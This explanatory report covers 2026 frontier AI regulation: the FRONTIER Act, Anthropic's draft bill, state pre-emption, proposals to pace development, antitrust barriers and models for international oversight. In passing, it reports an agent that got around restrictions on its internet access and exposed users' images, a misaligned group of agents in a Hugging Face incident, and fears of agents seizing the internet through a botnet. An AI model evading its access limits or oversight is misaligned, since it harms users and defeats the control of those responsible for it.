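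The bill uses California's figure of 10²⁶ calculations but adds a test based on spending. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
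| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework that the company must follow; an annual audit of whether it does |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

A laboratory that spends billions on research but sells very little could therefore have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

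Under the bill, companies would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them. Violations could cost $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

For very large developers, the evaluator would judge whether the precautions are adequate and could see unredacted records at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This gives regulators a real standard, but a loose one. It could permit a 1% chance of catastrophe, a level of risk few people would accept when boarding an aircraft. For example, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $10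 trillion would meet the standard, because the expected loss is only $100 billion.

The evaluators would have to be independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing their licences would have to be evaluators' main incentive to be careful.

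The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The power to suspend internal use would cover systems such as Anthropic's Model 2.

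Two details could weaken the bill in practice. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so an efficient new model could fall outside the law no matter how dangerous it was. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, though the Under Secretary would have to write most of the rules. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for three sets of these rules.

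### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Many safety advocates disagreed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker:

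| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
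| Who can tighten the standards | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Only Congress |

Both bills let developers pay their evaluators. Without a licence that could be revoked, evaluators would have a strong reason to attract customers with cheap, undemanding audits, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock argued when the draft appeared.

The case for going through a court is that a government could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim accepts that this fear probably shaped Anthropic's draft, since the administration had already targeted the company. The FRONTIER Act also lets companies go to court, but differs mainly in keeping the model suspended while the judges decide. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use unless the court intervenes early. If the danger is imminent, waiting for the court could defeat the purpose of the power.

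The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find some provisions better than those in the FRONTIER Act, including the ones on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

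Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some other criticisms.

### Should federal law override state law?

Both federal proposals would pre-empt state law, replacing state rules on the same subject with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the bill would affect existing laws despite the word "new". States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could choose to receive reports under the federal law and sue companies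 that broke it. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid fifty sets of state rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a single national standard that would give developers clear rules. State laws on frontier safety currently conflict only slightly, because New York largely copied California's law. The conflict would grow if states set different safety standards or required separate audits of the same model.

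Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a federal law could become outdated with no state able to fill the gap. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The objection is weaker against the July bill, which would override a narrower set of state laws and let a federal official update the standards. It applies fully to Anthropic's draft, which would need a new act of Congress for every change. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal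 law.

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these efforts depend on judges agreeing that existing federal law conflicts with the state rules.

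The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control of the House from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the bill set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This would answer Bullock's main objection, but it would take away much of what companies hope to gain from a federal law, because a stricter California rule, for example, would still apply to them. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means when, for instance, one law requires faster reports and another requires better audits.

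Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The current Congress ends in early January, and bills that have not passed by then expire. The FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced, and Trahan's floor would need support from the White House or from enough Republicans to override a veto.

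### Early tests of enforcement

In early December 2026, there was little public enforcement to judge these laws by. The Commission's powers were only four months old, and the RAISE Act had not taken effect.

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. Vague wording can therefore protect a company in court when a law requires the company to follow its own framework.

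Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on it. The act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people. California has far more money and political weight to defend SB 53, but smaller states may conclude that ambitious AI laws are hard to keep.

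### Costs and who bears them

Companies complain most about the outside audits in the federal proposals. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry critics of the June draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Evaluators with full access could leak trade secrets, and an unfinished audit could delay a product.

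Audits are also a greater burden for smaller companies because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, would pay 3% of its annual development budget, while one that spends $10 billion over the same period would pay 0.3%. The bill's tiers reduce this effect by requiring continuing assessment only for the very large companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so a small company that trained a large enough model would have all the duties, though the code lets smaller firms meet them in simpler ways.

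A related worry is that these laws entrench the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks, safety teams and lawyers before SB 53 passed, and the law largely requires what they were already doing. A newcomer has to build all of this from scratch. But a newcomer earning $500 million a year can afford to, and exempting small companies' dangerous models would expose the public to the same harm.

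The leading companies' lobbying also fits poorly with the idea that they want strict rules to keep rivals out. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the company's federal draft would have weakened regulators rather than raised the cost of entry. The evidence better supports the worry that large developers use their influence to make rules easier for themselves.

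A shortage of licensed evaluators could still become a barrier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition among specialist firms to improve the assessments. That depends on having enough firms, and few organisations today have both the skill to test frontier models and no financial ties to the industry. If demand exceeded supply, the largest developers could outbid the rest for evaluators' time. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many licensed evaluators there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

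## Proposals to slow the pace of development

None of these laws limits how fast developers may improve their models. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for such a limit. They use the term "pacing" to mean slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter on the pace of AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later had 1,171 signatories, warns that once companies automate AI research, capabilities may advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing down.

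The signatories asked only for the ability to slow development, which probably made it easier for executives to join them. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories also explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why their employers weren't already doing so.

### Amodei's case for slowing now

In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow down. He believed AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause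 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. Models at the time could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Today's models show such behaviour. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

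His plan has three steps. Embedded evaluators would check, among other things, whether companies kept their promises to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' support, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman said pacing would have a downside but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

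### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Amodei's first reason is hard to check because the companies hold the best evidence. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled by July supports it, although researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. METR calculated from these data that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers add computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

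Extra computing power alone therefore probably doesn't explain the change. But better data or new ideas from human researchers could also lower perplexity, so the record can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. The text OpenAI used was its own internal code, which outsiders cannot examine. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from reasoning at length.

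Companies also report that AI writes most of their code, but this is weaker evidence of faster research than it sounds. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and running experiments takes 60%, making the programming ten times faster reduces the total to 4% + 60% = 64% of the original time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to choose better experiments or reduce the computing they require.

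Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI very probably sped up in 2026, and AI probably contributed, though how much is much less certain. A speed limit on development would be most useful if AI contributed a lot, because each new model would then help developers build the next one sooner.

### The November principles

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

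| Principle | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| A speed limit | A waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve future ones |
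| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. His proposal is much stronger on outside testing and on blocking models than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October.

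The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei sees no need to stop companies from using AI to write data filters and make their chips work more efficiently, as they have for years. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, he suggests that companies wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

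Requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its research usually delays that research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the new model would let the company do research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the rule delays its research by 20 days. If the new model would triple the pace, the same wait causes a 40-day delay. The rule therefore delays research most when AI contributes most to it.

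The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

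That last assumption matters because a company could otherwise release many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before. A regulator would also have to define when a model is finished, so that it knows when to start counting time, and what counts as capabilities research. Better software for running experiments, for example, helps both people who study safety and people who build stronger models. Evaluators could check compliance by examining records of the models that staff used on each project, but they would need clear rules for such borderline cases.

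### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

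Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also did not mention a role for government. Agreeing on such details will be difficult. In October Altman had briefed employees on three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

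Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. All these limits restrict different things:

| Limit | What a regulator would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Days between finishing a model and using it for capabilities research | Separating capabilities research from other work |
| Research compute cap | Computing power spent on AI research | Better methods get more from the same computing power |
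| Capability limit | Perplexity or another score | Scores from different companies are hard to compare |
| Safeguards at each threshold | Test results and the company's case for safety | Experts disagree about what is safe enough |

A compute cap is probably the easiest of these proposals to measure, since processors and electricity use leave physical evidence. Requiring adequate safeguards at each threshold targets the danger more directly, but it depends on risk assessment, which is still an immature science. A regulator could combine the two, using the cap to limit the damage if it misjudges the safeguards.

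### What Anthropic did, and how much it slows things down

Anthropic has taken three steps on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei acknowledged it was much shorter than the 60 days he had proposed, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

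Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", while the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between American developers, which are rarely more than a few months, so Anthropic could lose much of a lead in six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates how much later dangerous AI will arrive, and most of the work leading to it continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers are still running experiments with existing models and can apply what they learn to the delayed model.

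If the delayed model would make research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by roughly 42 − (42 ÷ 1.06), or about 2.4 days. Lifland thinks his more elaborate model slightly underestimates the delay. The 14-day wait should cause a longer delay if Anthropic keeps it, because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland expects this wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

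Days of delay only partly measure what the pause achieves. Anthropic says the pause's main aims are to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if capabilities arrive no later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

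Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up with its declared six-week pause in pretraining. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that by comparing the company's earlier plans with its use of computing power.

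OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after a series of incidents. In one, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网.

### Why companies race

A simple game shows why companies that would all prefer to slow down may still race. Two companies each choose whether to slow or race, and the numbers show how good the result is for them:

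| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

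A promise to slow changes nothing if nobody can check it, because each company still gains by breaking it. If a regulator catches a racing company with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, both companies will slow when *q* × *P* is greater than 1, because racing gains a company one point whatever its rival does. The penalty must be worth more than 2 points if the regulator catches half of all violations, and more than 10 if it catches a tenth. Better verification therefore allows smaller penalties, but fines as small as California's would not deter a company that stood to gain billions.

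The incentives change if racing could cause a disaster that hurts both companies. Suppose the disaster would take 10 points from each company and has a 20% chance of happening if either one races. Each company then loses an average of 2 points if either races. Racing against a company that slows now gives 4 − 2 = 2 points, which is less than the 3 points from slowing, so neither company wants to be the first to race. But if B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing. It is therefore stable for both companies to slow or for both to race, and A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow. Verification can now work without any penalty, by reassuring each company that the other is slowing.

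This depends on how likely the companies think a disaster is. With these numbers, a company that puts the chance below 10% still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Companies can therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is mutual self-protection or a sacrifice. Real companies also face this choice repeatedly and care about more than profit, which may be why Anthropic was willing to delay on its own.

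### The antitrust obstacle

Competing companies could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because these agreements usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

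A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

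American officials have been hostile to the idea. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Congress was more receptive at one point. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

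Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted the authorities to issue guidance. One form of guidance is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

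The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting misaligned models is fairly easy to defend, while a joint decision to train nothing larger until June looks much more like an illegal restriction of competition. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits carries this risk if companies adopt it among themselves. A law that set a waiting period for everyone would largely avoid it, because each company would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with its rivals.

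### How much to slow down

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and some researchers have drafted treaties. In his view, pausing before an agreement is reached would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

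The plan's weakness is that pausing before an agreement gives China a reason to prolong the talks, since each month would reduce the American lead. Resuming development if the talks failed would limit that loss, but someone would have to decide when they had failed, and people who feared AI more than China would want to wait longer.

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

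Amodei would like an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed too or fell further behind. Amodei relies partly on export controls to hold China back, and he supports three bills on the subject. His moderate plan therefore depends on what happens in China almost as much as the AI Futures Project's plan does.

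The US administration rejects a slowdown. In September, President Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

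There are serious arguments against slowing down. If AI leads to new treatments, people will die during each year of delay whom those treatments would have saved. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It is also reasonable to suspect a leading company of self-interest when it calls for a slowdown, since it may gain if its rivals have less chance to catch up. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

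But a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. Karpf's point is a better argument for letting governments set the pace than for setting no limit. The administration's fear of losing to China is harder to answer, because an American law could stop American companies from racing one another but could not slow Chinese companies.

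## Proposals for an international oversight body

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission suggested a way to reach developers beyond any one country's laws. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests.

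Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

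The leaders worded their call cautiously. They ask companies for mandatory testing, although only a law could make the tests mandatory. They ask UN members to explore an institution without committing anyone to found one, and they don't mention a power to block models. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) points out that the call does not bind the countries that signed it.

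The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France joined two days later. By 25 September Perspektif counted 26 countries, and by mid-October there were more than 30. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, Japan and India had also not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week, though, that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

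Britain and Japan did sign a related text in November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI, or the American and Chinese governments. The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and warn one another of serious incidents. The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

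The Paris signatories cited the September call but did not repeat its proposal for an institution. The closest they came was agreeing to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing incident reports would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a campaign and research group, complained that the text lacked teeth. The complaint is fair, because the declaration contains no penalties. It also relies on safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the declaration adds little in countries that have none.

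### Six functions of oversight

People who call for international oversight of AI can mean very different things. A panel that summarises research needs little more than a budget and good scientists, while a body that can forbid a model needs governments to give up some of their sovereignty. Most proposals combine some of these six functions:

| Function | What a body would do for AI | Closest existing model |
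|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Report what researchers know about the risks | The UN's climate panel |
| Standard-setting | Define adequate tests and safeguards | Civil aviation and banking |
| Testing | Examine models, or recognise other bodies' tests | National aviation regulators |
| Verification | Check that states and companies keep their promises | Nuclear inspection |
| Convening | Call states together when a model crosses a threshold | World Health Organization emergencies |
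| Power to forbid | Stop the training, use or release of a model | None that works without the great powers' consent |

A panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could establish what is known about AI before diplomats debate remedies. The IPCC's scientists review published studies rather than conduct new research, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dismiss the findings later. But climate scientists mostly work with public data, while much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies. The IPCC's last full assessment also took about eight years. OpenAI released a new flagship model about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace even an annual report would have to cover almost five generations of models.

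The usual precedent for setting standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. It sets minimum safety standards, which national regulators apply. ICAO audits the regulators but does not certify aircraft itself. Countries generally recognise one another's certificates but may refuse those that fall below the minimum, so a country's airlines can lose business if its regulator is weak. An AI body could use the same incentive. Countries would accept an AI model tested in London or Tokyo if the tests met the common standard.

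Aviation differs from AI in two relevant ways. An airliner has to enter a country's airspace to do harm there, while a model can attack computers in a country where nobody has approved it, even before its release. An AI agency founded now would also have to write its standards without the decades of accident investigations that ICAO can draw on.

The Basel Committee, which central bankers from a small group of rich countries set up in 1974, is a less formal model. It agrees minimum standards for banks but has no legal authority, so its members write the standards into their own laws. A similar arrangement would suit AI because a handful of countries are home to nearly all frontier developers, and a small club could start without a treaty. Its weakness is that members can exempt any firm they choose. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, American regulators had exempted banks of its size from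 the full Basel liquidity standard.

An international body might not need its own testing laboratory, because national institutes already test models and compare methods through an international network. A central laboratory would help countries that cannot afford an institute, but it would have to hold versions of many companies' models without safeguards, making it an especially attractive target for thieves. Governments would also hesitate to give it the classified knowledge of weapons that makes their own tests valuable. Mutual recognition of national tests avoids both problems, provided that someone checks the quality of each institute's testing.

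### Inspection, alarms and prohibitions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known model for verification. Its inspectors account for nuclear material and look for signs that a country has diverted any. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and plan inspections to detect in time if that much goes missing. The agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Before 1991, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, partly because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Governments responded with a 1997 protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

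Model weights are much harder to account for than plutonium, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. Chips are easier to count, so most schemes for verifying AI agreements start with them.

The political comparison with nuclear inspection is even less encouraging. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would need the opposite arrangement, because the countries with the most advanced developers most need inspecting. Eoin Micheál McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that arms control history offers both valuable and unhelpful parallels for AI, and that people sometimes choose among them too selectively. The inspectors' experience in Iraq is a useful parallel, since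 an AI inspectorate limited to declared data centres would also miss undeclared ones.

The September call's proposal to convene states when a threshold is reached resembles the World Health Organization's procedure for epidemics. A country must notify the organisation within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The director-general can then convene a committee of experts and declare an emergency. During the COVID-19 outbreak, the committee first met on 22 January 2020 and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. This spread information quickly but did not make governments act on it, and many took no drastic measures until March.

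If such a procedure had existed for AI, OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra might have triggered a meeting 27 days before the release. But OpenAI set that threshold itself, and Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, so an equally dangerous Anthropic model would not have triggered a meeting. Companies would also have a reason to rate their models just below the threshold if crossing it meant a meeting of thirty governments. The procedure would therefore need a common threshold and someone other than the developer to assess models against it.

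The power to forbid is the hardest function to find a precedent for. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, and the IAEA cannot close a reactor. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first, and the plan failed. An AI agency could face a similar dispute over timing if the leading country asked others to accept limits while it still had the best models.

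States can also ban certain AI behaviors and uses by treaty without giving an international body the power to rule on individual models. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA and other groups launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. National regulators and courts could enforce such a list. This requires much less of governments than a world regulator would, although a country that suspected another of cheating would still want a way to check.

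### The American plans

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in mid-2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testers to evaluate frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. All three thought the United States should lead, and none proposed a broad crackdown on AI.

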